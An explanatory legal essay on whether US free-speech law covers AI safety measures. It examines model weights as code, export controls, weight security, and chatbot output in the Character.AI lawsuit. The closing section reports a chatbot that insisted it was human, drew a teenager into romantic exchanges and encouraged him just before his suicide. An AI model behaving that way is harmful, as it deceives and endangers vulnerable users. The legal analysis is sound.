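# Frontier AI safety measures that regulate conduct rather than speech

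## How American law separates conduct from speech

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Statutes often define them by the computing power used to train them. Many of their abilities can help or harm. For example, a model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software can help the hospital repair it or help a thief break in. To make harmful uses less likely, American lawmakers can require a company to guard its model, report on it, pay for the damage it does, block some of its answers, or wait for permission before releasing it.

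These measures can serve the same purpose, but American courts treat them differently. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids Congress and the states to abridge the freedom of speech. Most business regulation does not raise First Amendment issues. However, a rule about what a company may publish, or what its product may tell a customer, can conflict with the amendment, and a judge may suspend such a rule before it takes effect. A measure's exposure, meaning how likely a free-speech challenge is and how hard the measure would be to defend, depends heavily on exactly what the law requires people to do.

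### One goal written as seven laws

Take a state that wants to keep a model that finds software flaws away from attackers. Its legislature could try any of seven laws.

- Secure the weights: the developer must guard the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that, run with the model's software, are the working model) so that outsiders and rogue employees cannot copy them.
- Report training runs: the developer must tell a state agency when it trains a model above a set amount of computing power, and must hand over the results of its hacking tests.
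- Protect whistleblowers: the developer may not fire, demote or sue an employee who warns the authorities about a danger.
- Pay for harm: if the developer was careless and an intruder used the model to break into a company's network, the developer must compensate the company.
- Filter outputs: the developer must make the model refuse requests for working attack code. (An output is whatever a model produces for a user, such as text, images or code.)
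- License release: the developer may not offer the model to the public until an agency has examined and approved it.
- Ban publication: the developer may not publish the weights, or research that explains how to build such a model.

The laws overlap. A company that posts its model weights on a public website breaks both the first law and the last, although the first reads like a rule about security and the last like a rule about publishing.

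### Coverage

Before a court can decide whether a law violates the First Amendment, it has to decide whether the Amendment applies to the activity at all. Lawyers call this coverage. It is separate from protection, because a person whose activity is covered can make a free-speech argument and can still lose. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a case about computer files for printing guns, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit relied on this distinction and placed the burden on the person who claims that the Amendment applies.

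The First Amendment's coverage needs a limit because almost any act can communicate something. Robbing a bank can teach others how to rob one, but nobody has a First Amendment right to do it. The Third Circuit borrowed this example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr and applied the same reasoning to computer programs. A law against distributing viruses or ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) is not automatically unconstitutional just because somebody wrote the program. A badly drafted law of this kind could still be struck down.

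Under the Supreme Court's working definition, conduct that uses no words counts as speech if the person intends to convey a particular message and viewers are likely to understand it. Lawfare's 2024 essay *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* quotes this definition. An intruder who exploits a flaw in a bank's server meets neither condition, even if an engineer who is watching learns a lot from the attack. Model weights and model outputs are harder to classify, and courts and scholars disagree about both.

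### Content and the levels of scrutiny

If the First Amendment covers an activity, courts next consider why the law applies to it. A content-based law applies because of what someone says, while a content-neutral law, such as a city's limit on loudspeaker volume at night, burdens speech regardless of what anyone says.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) restates the general rule for laws that restrict speech based on its content. Courts presume such laws unconstitutional and apply strict scrutiny, a test few laws pass because the government must prove that its restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The rule exempts a few long-established categories of speech, including fraud, defamation and "fighting words". Laws that restrict a particular viewpoint, such as a ban on leaflets against a war, are even less likely to survive than laws that restrict a whole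 subject, such as a ban on all leaflets about the war. The Court says governments must nearly always avoid viewpoint discrimination.

Content-neutral laws usually face intermediate scrutiny. The law must further an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and it must not burden much more speech than necessary. It does not have to be the least restrictive option, as Lawfare points out, and the Supreme Court has accepted interests as ordinary as preventing petty crime. A law that raises no speech problem needs only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose, which almost any serious safety rule has.

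These standards differ so much that the choice between them often decides the case. Litigants therefore spend much of their effort on the preliminary question of what kind of law is at issue.

### Laws aimed at conduct

On 31 March 1966 David Paul O'Brien burned his draft registration card on the steps of the South Boston Courthouse, in front of a crowd that included FBI agents. He wanted to win people over to his antiwar beliefs. Congress had made it a crime the year before to destroy such a card knowingly. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the justices were willing to assume that the burning was partly communication, and they upheld the conviction anyway. Their reasoning became the standard test for an incidental burden, which is a side effect on speech of a law aimed at conduct. Such a law stands if it meets four conditions:

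1. The law is within the government's constitutional power. Congress may raise armies, so it may run a system of registration for the draft.
2. The law furthers an important or substantial interest. The cards proved that a man had registered, helped draft boards find his file, reminded him to report a new address, and made forgery easier to trace.
3. The interest is unrelated to suppressing expression. The statute applied equally to a man who burned his card alone in his kitchen, because the draft system lost a card either way.
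4. The restriction on speech is no greater than the interest requires. The Court could see no more precise way to keep the cards available than to forbid people to destroy them.

The third condition matters most. The Court contrasted O'Brien's case with a California law it had struck down in 1931, which banned displaying a flag as a sign of opposition to organized government. The harm California feared from such displays came from the message itself.

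O'Brien also argued that Congress really meant to silence protesters. He had some evidence, since the Senate committee had complained in its report of "defiant" destruction of draft cards by "dissident persons". The Court declined to strike down an otherwise valid law on the basis of what a few legislators had said about it. On that reasoning, a court would not strike down a law on securing model weights merely because its sponsor gave a speech condemning what chatbots write.

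Unlike O'Brien's conduct, the offending conduct in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc.* (1986) expressed nothing. A deputy sheriff in New York state had watched customers of an adult bookshop engage in sex acts on the premises, and men there had offered him sex for money at least four times. State law provided for a one-year closure of any building used for prostitution. New York's highest court applied the O'Brien test and ruled for the shop on the fourth condition, reasoning that an order could have stopped the sexual activity without closing a bookseller.

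The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the entire O'Brien test, not just its fourth condition, did not apply because the closure law punished conduct with no expressive element. Every legal penalty has some effect on speech. A person who pays damages has less money for political advertisements, and a thief in prison cannot speak in the park. The shop had no First Amendment objection to the closure, just as it would have had none to a closure for fire-code violations. The Court said First Amendment scrutiny would apply if conduct with a significant expressive element drew the penalty, or if a law about non-expressive activity inevitably singled out people engaged in expression, as Minnesota's tax on large purchases of ink and newsprint had singled out newspapers.

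The second situation is more useful to an AI developer. A security duty that applied to every holder of dangerous software would closely resemble a fire code. If the duty applied only to companies whose models write and talk, a developer could compare it to the ink tax. That comparison works only if a court accepts that making such models is expressive activity. The comparison is weaker if the statute sets its coverage by computing power, because it would then also reach models that design proteins.

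Three justices dissented in *Arcara*. Justice Blackmun argued that closing a bookshop for a year directly and substantially burdens speech, whatever the reason for the closure, and that the state should have had to show that milder remedies, such as arresting the customers, would not work. He warned that officials now had a loophole for getting rid of books they disliked. The majority answered that the owners could sell the same books elsewhere, though the owners said zoning changes had made this impossible. It added that proof of a pretext would support a claim of selective prosecution. Justice O'Connor went further in a concurrence, writing that ordinary First Amendment review would apply if a city used a nuisance law as a pretext to close a shop for selling indecent books.

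Conspiracy, solicitation and blackmail are crimes even though they consist largely of words. The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co* (1949), in which a union of ice peddlers picketed a company to make it stop selling ice to non-union peddlers. The picketing was peaceful, but the agreement the union wanted would have violated Missouri's law against restraint of trade, and a state court ordered the picketing to stop. The justices upheld the order. Justice Black wrote, in a sentence that later courts rely on, that a state may outlaw a course of conduct even if people "initiated, evidenced or carried out" part of it through language (quoted in Vile 2009, *Giboney v. Empire Storage and Ice Co*).

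The U.S. Supreme Court read that sentence narrowly in *Chiles*, looking for a close causal connection between the speech and some separately unlawful conduct. A looser reading would let a state ban any speech that might lead to a crime. Sending an intruder attack code for a break-in that night plainly has such a connection. The connection is much less clear when someone publishes an analysis of the flaw that the code exploits, which both network administrators and criminals can read.

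### Prior restraint and compelled speech

A prior restraint is a government order or licence requirement that stops speech before it happens, rather than penalising it afterwards. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which matters most for licensing proposals. In *Arcara*, the U.S. Supreme Court concluded that the closure order was not a prior restraint because the owners remained free to sell every book at another address and the order did not rest on any advance decision that particular material was forbidden. A rule requiring an agency's approval before a model is released has the form of a licence, but whether it is a prior restraint on speech depends on whether releasing a model is speech.

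Compelled speech is a legal duty to say or publish something. The Supreme Court treats it as a regulation of content because the speaker must deliver a message the state has chosen. In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), it ruled against California's requirement that crisis pregnancy clinics make certain statements to their clients. Courts are more lenient toward laws that require only factual, uncontroversial information in commercial speech, and much litigation over corporate reporting is about whether a disclosure fits that description.

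### Why the label "conduct" does not settle a case

A government defending a law has good reason to argue that it regulates conduct, as Vermont did with its law on prescription data. Pharmacies hold records of which doctors prescribe which drugs, and drug companies buy this information to plan their sales visits. Vermont barred the sale and use of the information for marketing without the doctor's consent. The Congressional Research Service's *Sorrell v. IMS Health, Inc* (2011) reports that one federal appeals court had already upheld similar laws in Maine and New Hampshire as restrictions on conduct, while another struck down Vermont's.

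In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down Vermont's law too. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011)* quotes Justice Kennedy's statement that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech". Vermont had also argued that the law was a commercial regulation with only an incidental effect on expression. The Court rejected this argument because the law's burden was "based on the content of speech and the identity of the speaker" (quoted in Inside Privacy). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2011) noted that a state may still regulate economic activity even where this incidentally burdens speech.

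Kennedy's sentence appeals to technology companies because almost everything they sell is information, but it probably proves less than it seems to. The Third Circuit has since pointed out that the Court did not need the sentence to reach its result. The Court assumed that prescription data might be a mere commodity and struck down the law anyway, because Vermont had set out to suppress marketing messages that conflicted with its own goals. On this reading, *Sorrell* does not turn every data rule into a speech rule. It does make the refusal in *O'Brien* to look at motive less reassuring for legislators, since Vermont's aim counted against the state.

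In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the federal government defended a ban on "material support" to designated foreign terrorist organizations by arguing that the ban regulated conduct. Most such support is money, weapons or other things that nobody would call speech, but the plaintiffs wanted to give advice and training, for example on how to use international law to resolve disputes peacefully. The U.S. Supreme Court later explained in *Chiles* that the statute often regulated conduct, but that it regulated these plaintiffs' speech because of its content and so had to meet a demanding standard of review.

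The government then won under that standard, making this one of the rare content-based restrictions to survive. Lawfare lists speech that materially assists foreign terrorists among the kinds the Court lets governments restrict. For a law about dangerous AI assistance, the case defeats the claim that "assistance" is automatically conduct, but it also shows that a grave enough danger can justify a restriction on advice. The restriction covered help to specified organizations, however, and a rule against giving the same information to anyone who asks would be considerably broader.

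*Chiles* is the most recent and most emphatic of these cases. Kaley Chiles is a licensed counsellor in Colorado who uses only talk therapy. A 2019 state law prohibited licensed counsellors from practising "conversion therapy" on minors, which it defined to include any attempt to change a client's sexual orientation or gender identity. Two lower courts classed the law as a regulation of professional conduct that affected speech incidentally, applied the rational-connection standard, and ruled for the state. On 31 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one.

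Justice Gorsuch's opinion does not dispute that Colorado's law regulates conduct in many of its applications, such as electric shocks, but holds that this does not matter when the person before the court only speaks. "The First Amendment is no word game," he wrote, and calling the speech a "treatment" could not change what the state was regulating. The law also discriminated by viewpoint, because it allowed a counsellor to affirm a young client's identity but forbade her to help the client change it. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny, with what SCOTUSblog called a strong hint that the ban would fail.

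In *Chiles*, the U.S. Supreme Court also clarified when a law's burden on speech is incidental. The government must show either that the law restricts speech only because the speech is integrally tied to unlawful conduct, as in *Giboney*, or that it restricts expressive conduct only for reasons unrelated to the message, as when an ordinance against outdoor fires stops someone from burning a flag. Colorado could show neither. It does not help a government to show that its law mostly covers conduct.

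The Court was more accepting of malpractice law, which Colorado had offered as a precedent. A patient who sues for malpractice must prove an injury and show that the professional's breach of duty caused it, and the Court thought such requirements can leave breathing room for speech. Colorado's law allowed fines and the loss of a licence without proof of harm.

Justice Jackson, the lone dissenter, thought the majority had overlooked the setting. Chiles was "not speaking in the ether", Jackson wrote, but treating children under a state licence, and states have long set standards for treatment. Jackson considered a restriction on the words that make up a treatment incidental to the regulation of medicine. Had the majority adopted this position, it would have helped anyone defending rules for AI systems that give medical or security advice.

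Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, agreed with the majority but noted that it had not decided how to treat a law about what counsellors say that is content-based but doesn't favour a viewpoint. Such a law would be "different and more difficult", she wrote, because the Court has sometimes relaxed its standard where it saw no real risk of official censorship. A rule that a model must refuse to write attack code is closer to that kind of law than to Colorado's, because it singles out a kind of content but does not seem to suppress any particular opinion. However, Kagan was writing about health care, and she spoke for only two justices.

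After *Chiles*, a court could not rule against the company that posts its weights on a public website simply because the state had charged it under the law about locks. The court would first have to decide whether posting weights is speech. If it is, the court would then ask why the state objects to the posting. The state has an argument like the one about outdoor fires if it objects because anyone can run the weights to break into networks, but not if it objects to what people might learn by studying them.

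## New Jersey's ban on printable-gun files and the status of model weights

American courts have faced a question much like the one about posting model weights, in long-running lawsuits over files for printing guns. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, distributes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make the Liberator, a working single-shot plastic pistol without a serial number. Like weights, the files do nothing until a machine uses them, and nobody can recall them once they are on the internet. New Jersey made it a crime to send them to most people in the state.

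### The New Jersey statute

In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general told the company to stop publishing its files for state residents and threatened to sue under the state's nuisance and negligence laws. The company took the files off its website and for a few months mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. That November the legislature made it a crime to print a gun or gun part without a manufacturer's licence, and a separate crime to distribute to an unlicensed person in New Jersey a digital model that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make one.

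The printing ban regulates manufacturing, but the distribution ban restricts communication, because it defines "distribute" to include publishing, displaying and advertising as well as selling and lending. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026), written for the company, sets out that definition. The company sued together with the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group whose members want the files.

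The company also argued that the statute was too vague to obey, since a file that one programmer can use may be useless to another. The Third Circuit disagreed because the statute covers a narrow class of files, and juries can decide the factual question of whether a given file can program a printer to make a gun. A legislature could define model weights just as precisely by their form, but it would have trouble defining them by their function. Unlike a pistol file, which only makes pistols, the weights of a general-purpose model "may be used" to write a school essay or to break into a bank, so the same phrase would cover nearly every capable model.

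### What Bernstein, Junger and Corley held

In the trial court the company argued that all computer code is speech. It relied on three appeals-court decisions from 1999 to 2001, which differ in how they treat source code and object code. Source code is text that programmers write and read in a language such as C or Python. A program called a compiler translates it into object code, the string of 0s and 1s that a processor executes.

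As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle, which he described in an academic paper and two programs written in C. The State Department classed Snuffle as a munition and told him he needed a licence to "export" it, which included putting it on the internet. He sued, and won in the Ninth Circuit by two votes to one. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, Judge Fletcher (1999) held that the licensing rules, by then the Commerce Department's, were an unconstitutional prior restraint. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. No deadline applied to applications they referred to the President, and no court could review the final decision.

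To get that far, the court had to find that the rules burdened expression. Fletcher reasoned that programmers write source code for human readers, even though it is "destined for the maw of an automated, ruthlessly literal translator". The evidence also showed that cryptographers used it to state hypotheses and check each other's work. The court expressed no opinion on object code, because nobody had submitted evidence that people used it expressively. The law professor Rozenshtein (2024) writes in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the trial judge had treated object code as protected language too.

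Bernstein's victory has no force as precedent because the full Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. The rehearing never took place. Rozenshtein writes that the government settled, while the Third Circuit says the rehearing became moot. Courts still cite the opinion for its reasoning.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department let him export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but said the electronic version would need a licence if it contained controlled software. In *Junger v. Daley*, Chief Judge Martin (2000) held for the Sixth Circuit that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. He compared it to a musical score, which musicians can read but most people cannot. He thought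 the fact that code also does things was relevant only later, when a court asks whether the government may regulate it. He explained what object code is but did not rule on it.

Martin sent the case back for the trial court to consider newly amended regulations under intermediate scrutiny, so Junger did not immediately win the right to post his programs. Martin accepted that national security can outweigh the interest in speech, but wrote that the government must show that the harms are real and that its rule would reduce them.

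In *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the defendant had posted the source and object code of a program that unlocks DVD copy protection, and a federal statute forbade distributing such tools. As the Third Circuit recounts, the Second Circuit's analysis depended on who was communicating with whom. Under that analysis, a programmer's commands to a computer are never speech, while what a programmer conveys to an ordinary user through a program may or may not be. For code sent from one programmer to another, the court presumed that the First Amendment covers both source and object code, because a trained person can get information from either.

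*Corley* is therefore the only one of the three appeals decisions that extends First Amendment coverage to object code, and the government won it. The court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the statute because Congress had objected to the software's ability to unlock discs, which is not speech.

### The Third Circuit's test

On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit unanimously agreed that the First Amendment can cover code but refused to presume that it does. Building purely functional code may be no more expressive than building a working car engine. The court found the comparison with musical scores misleading, because playing music is always expressive, whereas code can carry out a task that expresses nothing.

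The judges preferred a comparison with navigational charts. In an older case, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, the Ninth Circuit had contrasted a book about mushrooms, which it called "pure thought and expression", with an aeronautical chart, which it likened to a compass. A chart contains information, but pilots use it as a tool. The comparison gives governments less support than it may seem, because *Winter* was a suit by readers who had trusted the mushroom book and fallen ill, and the court did not consider whether a state could forbid anyone to publish a chart.

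Under the Third Circuit's approach, a court deciding whether particular code is covered looks at five things:

1. the technical nature of the code, for example source or object code;
2. how people actually use it in context;
3. who is communicating through it and who (or what) receives the communication;
4. whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea, or both;
5. what it communicates, if anything.

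The court did not apply this test to the gun files because it found two gaps in the complaint. First, the company had not explained which of its files the statute covered. The files it listed ranged from technical design formats to plain-text notes about federal gun laws, and New Jersey's ban does not cover the notes. Second, the company had asserted only in general terms that every file expresses "technical, scientific, artistic, and political matter", without giving facts about what the files communicate to anyone. It had declined the trial judge's invitation to add such facts.

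Cody Wilson, the company's founder, rejected this account of the case. "We described what they did," he told Courthouse News, and he called the ruling an evasion. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) likewise complained of "legal technicalities". The judges never decided whether the files are speech, or whether the ban would survive if they are, but supporters of the law have overstated the ruling. Everytown Law, whose parent organization had backed New Jersey in court, published a commentary, *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026), whose headline suggests that the judges approved the ban.

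An earlier federal case over the same files also ended without an answer. In 2013 the State Department ordered Wilson to take down the Liberator files, saying that posting them exported "technical data" without approval. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the order while the case went on (Von Sohsten, 2026, *Is Code Protected Speech?*). The majority reasoned that files cannot be pulled back from the internet, so wrongly allowing publication would do permanent harm, while wrongly forbidding it for a time would do less. A dissenting judge replied that the government could not restrain lawful, unclassified information merely by invoking national security.

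The Supreme Court declined to hear that case (Certpool, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al*), and the government settled in 2018. A State Department spokesman later said the Justice Department had advised settling because the government would probably have lost on the First Amendment. Von Sohsten wrote that, as of April 2026, no federal court had definitively ruled on the merits.

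### The petition to the Supreme Court

The company asked the Supreme Court to review the New Jersey case on 10 August 2026. Half of the petition is about whether the suit belonged in Texas or New Jersey. In the other half, the company argues that the Third and Sixth Circuits now disagree about how the First Amendment applies to code. According to Blackman and Flores, the Sixth Circuit treats code that communicates as covered and then weighs its function, while the Third Circuit uses function as a reason to demand more evidence before the First Amendment applies at all. They compare code with threats and incitement, which also have practical effects, but courts ask whether the government may punish these, not whether they are speech. They also object that a plaintiff with an unfamiliar technology would need something like an expert report just to open a case.

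The Third Circuit expressly rejected the reasoning in *Junger*, but the disagreement is narrower than the petition suggests. *Junger* was about source code, and the government there did not dispute that programmers use source code to share ideas. The petition also describes a consensus among the other appeals courts, but *Corley* denies First Amendment coverage to commands addressed to a computer. The petition cites *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2022) as describing that consensus, but the government had conceded the point in that case.

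The case may also be poorly suited to settling the question. The company did not say which files the statute covers, which would be a problem under any test, including the Sixth Circuit's. Blackman and Flores respond that more technical detail could not remove the conflict between the two rules. They may be right, but the justices could still prefer to wait for a case with a fuller record.

New Jersey at first waived its right to respond in *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). The Supreme Court asked for a response on 24 September, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November. At the start of December, the docket listed no decision on whether the Court would take the case.

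The five-part test has since spread to a court in Florida. AmmoLand's *CTRL+PEW Sues California in Federal Court Over 3D-Printed Gun Files* (2026) reports that a Florida publisher sued two California officials, accusing them of trying to suppress its online material about printed guns. Blackman and Flores acknowledge that two weeks after the Third Circuit ruled, the Florida court called the Third Circuit's approach "persuasive" and denied the publisher temporary relief for lack of facts.

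### Are model weights speech?

Rozenshtein wrote his essay in reply to a group of civil-society organizations and academics who had warned the Commerce Department that export controls on published weights might violate the First Amendment. He accepts that code is sometimes speech, but only when people use it much as they use other forms of communication and its expressive role outweighs its functional one. He argues that weights meet neither condition. Developers do not generally use them to convey ideas to each other, and computers use them for inference, which means running the model on an input to get a result. People also cannot read weights, because a typical model is a list of billions of numbers. He illustrates this with a toy model, printing source code that a beginner in Python can follow next to weights that even a skilled engineer cannot interpret.

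This seems right about the ordinary case, although "instructions" is not quite the right word. Object code consists of instructions for a processor, whereas weights are numbers that a separate program multiplies with the user's input, so they are closer to data. Defense Distributed said the same of its design files, calling them "mere information stores" that do not run by themselves. The Third Circuit conceded that such files may not fit the division between source and object code, but did not pursue the question.

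Its five-part test would give different answers for different releases. If a company posts the weights of a large model so that customers can run it on their own machines, a court would probably find that the First Amendment does not cover the release. People cannot read the file, the recipients load it into software, and its purpose is functional. A university group that posts a small model's weights alongside a paper, so that other researchers can check the paper's claims, would have a fair chance of showing an expressive use, because this resembles the peer review that counted in Bernstein's favour. Either developer would have to include the facts about its release in its complaint.

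Under *Corley*, both developers would have a better chance of showing that the First Amendment covers their weights, to the extent that trained people can extract information from them. But if a law restricted weights because of what a computer can do with them, a court following *Corley* would apply intermediate scrutiny and might well uphold it. *Junger* offers the best argument for coverage because the court considered only whether a medium can carry ideas, but its holding is about a language that programmers read.

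Defenders of open weights can reply, among other arguments, that weights are like scientific data. People can't interpret raw seismograph readings by eye either, yet a ban on publishing them would look like a ban on science. Rozenshtein grants that weights are in a sense a highly compressed version of the training data, but answers that people mostly use them to run a model and only rarely as a description of anything. That answer is weaker for researchers who download weights to study them.

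Another argument for protecting weights is based on users' rights. The government could not ban the sale of a video game on the ground that its object code is not speech, because people have a right to play the game. Rozenshtein accepts that people may have a similar right to use AI models, but he doubts that it would protect the weights themselves, since most people use models over the internet and never need a copy. That reasoning does not cover people who have to run a model privately or want to modify it. Their claim to the weights depends on whether the model's outputs are speech, which is a separate dispute.

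A developer might also say that its weights record its own expressive choices: which texts to train on, which answers to reward, and what character the model should have. Blackman and Flores quote a remark by Justice Barrett that can support this argument. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media platforms select posts, she wrote that an algorithm may "simply implement human beings' inherently expressive choice", but she doubted whether the choice is still a human one when a company hands the decision to an AI model. The argument is easier to make about some models than others. A developer that trains a model to write in a certain voice has expressed something, but much of what a model learns, such as how to find a software flaw, reflects no message its developer wanted to send.

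Interpretability research, which tries to work out how trained models compute their answers, casts doubt on the claim that nobody can read weights. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a very small model trained to do addition in which sums wrap around after a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. They found that it had learned to represent numbers as rotations around a circle. Methods like theirs recover much less from large models. Rozenshtein allows for such work when he writes that nobody can understand a model without running it or using "sophisticated computational analysis".

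If interpretability keeps improving, the argument that weights are unreadable will get weaker. That might matter to a court that follows *Corley*, which turned on whether a trained person can get information from the code. Even then, weights would not necessarily be speech. Orin Kerr, in a passage that Rozenshtein quotes, imagined an inventor who explains a new padlock by handing it over to be taken apart. People could learn more about how the padlock works this way than from any book, but it would still be a lock. Similarly, interpretability researchers mostly learn from weights how the model works. Their findings often surprise the people who trained the model and are hard to call a message from the developer.

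Some releases would also be symbolic. A programmer might post weights to protest AI regulation, much as O'Brien burned his draft card. Rozenshtein thinks that the First Amendment would then apply but that the government would still win if its rule passed the O'Brien test.

### Export controls on weights

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which for the first time put model weights on the list of goods and technology that need an export licence. The new category, 4E091, covered the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations, with exceptions for some companies and destinations. It did not cover published weights. The department announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect.

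The exemption for published weights removed most of the First Amendment problem. Bernstein and Junger could sue because the rules stopped them from publishing. Software that was already publicly available was normally exempt from export control, as Fletcher noted, but the government had denied this exemption to encryption software. Category 4E091 restored it for weights. A company would have needed permission to send a secret model to a foreign data centre, but anyone who had put weights on the open internet would not have needed it, even though every foreign government could copy them. This works against the aim of keeping the technology from rivals, but it means the government would face a plaintiff who wants to ship a product rather than publish.

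The exemption was a choice, and a later rule could omit it. In 2020 the Commerce Department brought gun files that are ready to load into a printer under export control even when someone posts them online. A similar rule for weights would revive the dispute in *Bernstein*, including its complaints about open-ended discretion, missing deadlines and the lack of court review. (When the department used export controls against released models in June 2026, it did so by order, without a new weights category.)

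A licence requirement for technical information can survive a court challenge. In *Stagg v. U.S. Department of State*, a New York law firm wanted to teach seminars using technical data it had gathered from public sources, and challenged the licence requirement in the arms-export rules as a prior restraint. The firm lost, and the Second Circuit affirmed in 2020. The decision helps the government defend a licensing scheme against a general challenge. The case did not involve model weights, so it does not settle whether a developer could challenge the denial of a licence to publish them.

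### Publishing weights and losing them to thieves

A ban on publishing model weights and a law requiring developers to guard them can both aim to keep a dangerous model out of the wrong hands. The ban stops developers that want to release their models, while the security law applies to developers that want to keep theirs secret and requires them to use better locks, check their staff and watch for intruders. The security law doesn't suppress anything these developers want to say, though they could object to its cost, as any business can object to the cost of a fire code.

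Whether a security law regulates conduct or speech depends on its wording. A duty to prevent "unauthorized" access still allows open release, because the developer can authorize everyone. If the law instead required developers to prevent "any" outside access, it would forbid open release without mentioning publication, and an open-weight developer could challenge it with all the arguments above. New Jersey's definition of "distribute" would be a bad model for a security statute for the same reason, since it treats lending a file to a colleague the same as publishing it to the world. Security duties like those in California's vetoed SB 1047 are much easier to defend when they cover only theft and leaks.

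The law can punish someone who steals model weights without raising a free-speech problem. A stranger who finds the stolen weights online and reposts them has a stronger free-speech defense. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected people who passed on a recording of a phone call that someone else had illegally intercepted. The Third Circuit stressed that the call concerned union negotiations, a public issue, and that passing on the recording was like handing out a pamphlet. Stolen weights are not much like a pamphlet, so the stranger would first have to persuade a court that the First Amendment covers them.

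## Damages suits against chatbot makers and the status of model output

In lawsuits by bereaved families, American courts have begun to consider whether a model's outputs are speech. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself. She relied on Florida's general laws on negligence, defective products and deceptive business practices, not on any law about AI. The company argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims.

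### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Users of Character.AI talk to chatbots called Characters, which play fictional people, celebrities, teachers and therapists. Two former Google engineers founded the company after Google, citing its safety policies, refused to release a chatbot they had worked on. Garcia alleged that Characters stuttered, wrote "Uhm", appeared to be typing, and often insisted that they were real people. Until August 2024 the app was rated for ages twelve and over.

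Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023. He talked mostly to Characters based on *Game of Thrones*, especially one playing Daenerys Targaryen, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. By his mother's account, he became addicted within a couple of months, withdrew from his family and quit his basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. On 28 February 2024, five days after his parents took his phone away, he found it and told the Daenerys Character that he could come home to her right then. It replied that he should, and he killed himself moments later.

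A list of forbidden outputs would be unlikely to catch anything in that last exchange alone, but a jury in a damages case could read the exchange together with the ten months of messages before it.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims go forward, dismissing only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress (*Order*, 2025). At that stage she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Google stayed in the case because Garcia alleged that it had helped by supplying specialized computing services while knowing from its own research about the dangers.

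Conway agreed with Character Technologies on the preliminary point that it could assert its users' First Amendment right to receive speech. People normally cannot assert someone else's rights in court, but the Supreme Court has made exceptions for sellers, such as a beer vendor who defended the rights of young men to whom Oklahoma barred her from selling beer.

That right would help the company only if the Characters' messages were speech. The company compared them to video-game dialogue and social media conversations, both of which the First Amendment covers. Conway answered that the company had to show how a chatbot resembles these things and had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". She was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the output is speech.

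Conway left open for later in the case whether the outputs are protected speech, and a trial judge's order does not bind other courts. The Tech Justice Law Project, which took Garcia's side, went further than the ruling, telling its readers that the outputs are not protected speech because they lack human intention.

Critics thought the judge had avoided an easy question. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free-speech group FIRE called her First Amendment analysis "cursory", and in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman described a court visibly uncomfortable with new legal questions. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, made a similar criticism in *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025). The critics have a point about her reasoning, which relies on a question that Justice Barrett asked in a concurrence and did not answer.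 But the company had offered little more than analogies, much as Defense Distributed had offered little more than labels for its gun files.

Garcia's product-defect claim raised a related problem. Florida holds makers of defective products strictly liable, meaning without proof of carelessness. But courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products, and they have rejected such claims over violent video games and *Dungeons & Dragons*. Conway relied instead on cases about apps. In one, a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the company's app had distracted the driver, and a Florida court treated the app as a product because the claim did not concern ideas in it.

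She applied the same division to Character.AI, treating the app as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the missing age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, the inability to exclude indecent content, and the Characters' human mannerisms.

The first two are clearly about design, because the company could fix them without changing anything adult users read. The mannerisms are harder to classify. An actor's stutter is part of a performance, and a novelist who writes "Uhm" into a line of dialogue has made an expressive choice. Conway also reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the design defects, but this is true of almost any harmful output, since a model's design determines what it writes. If a later court accepts that reasoning without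 limits, plaintiffs could recast every complaint about a chatbot's words as one about its design.

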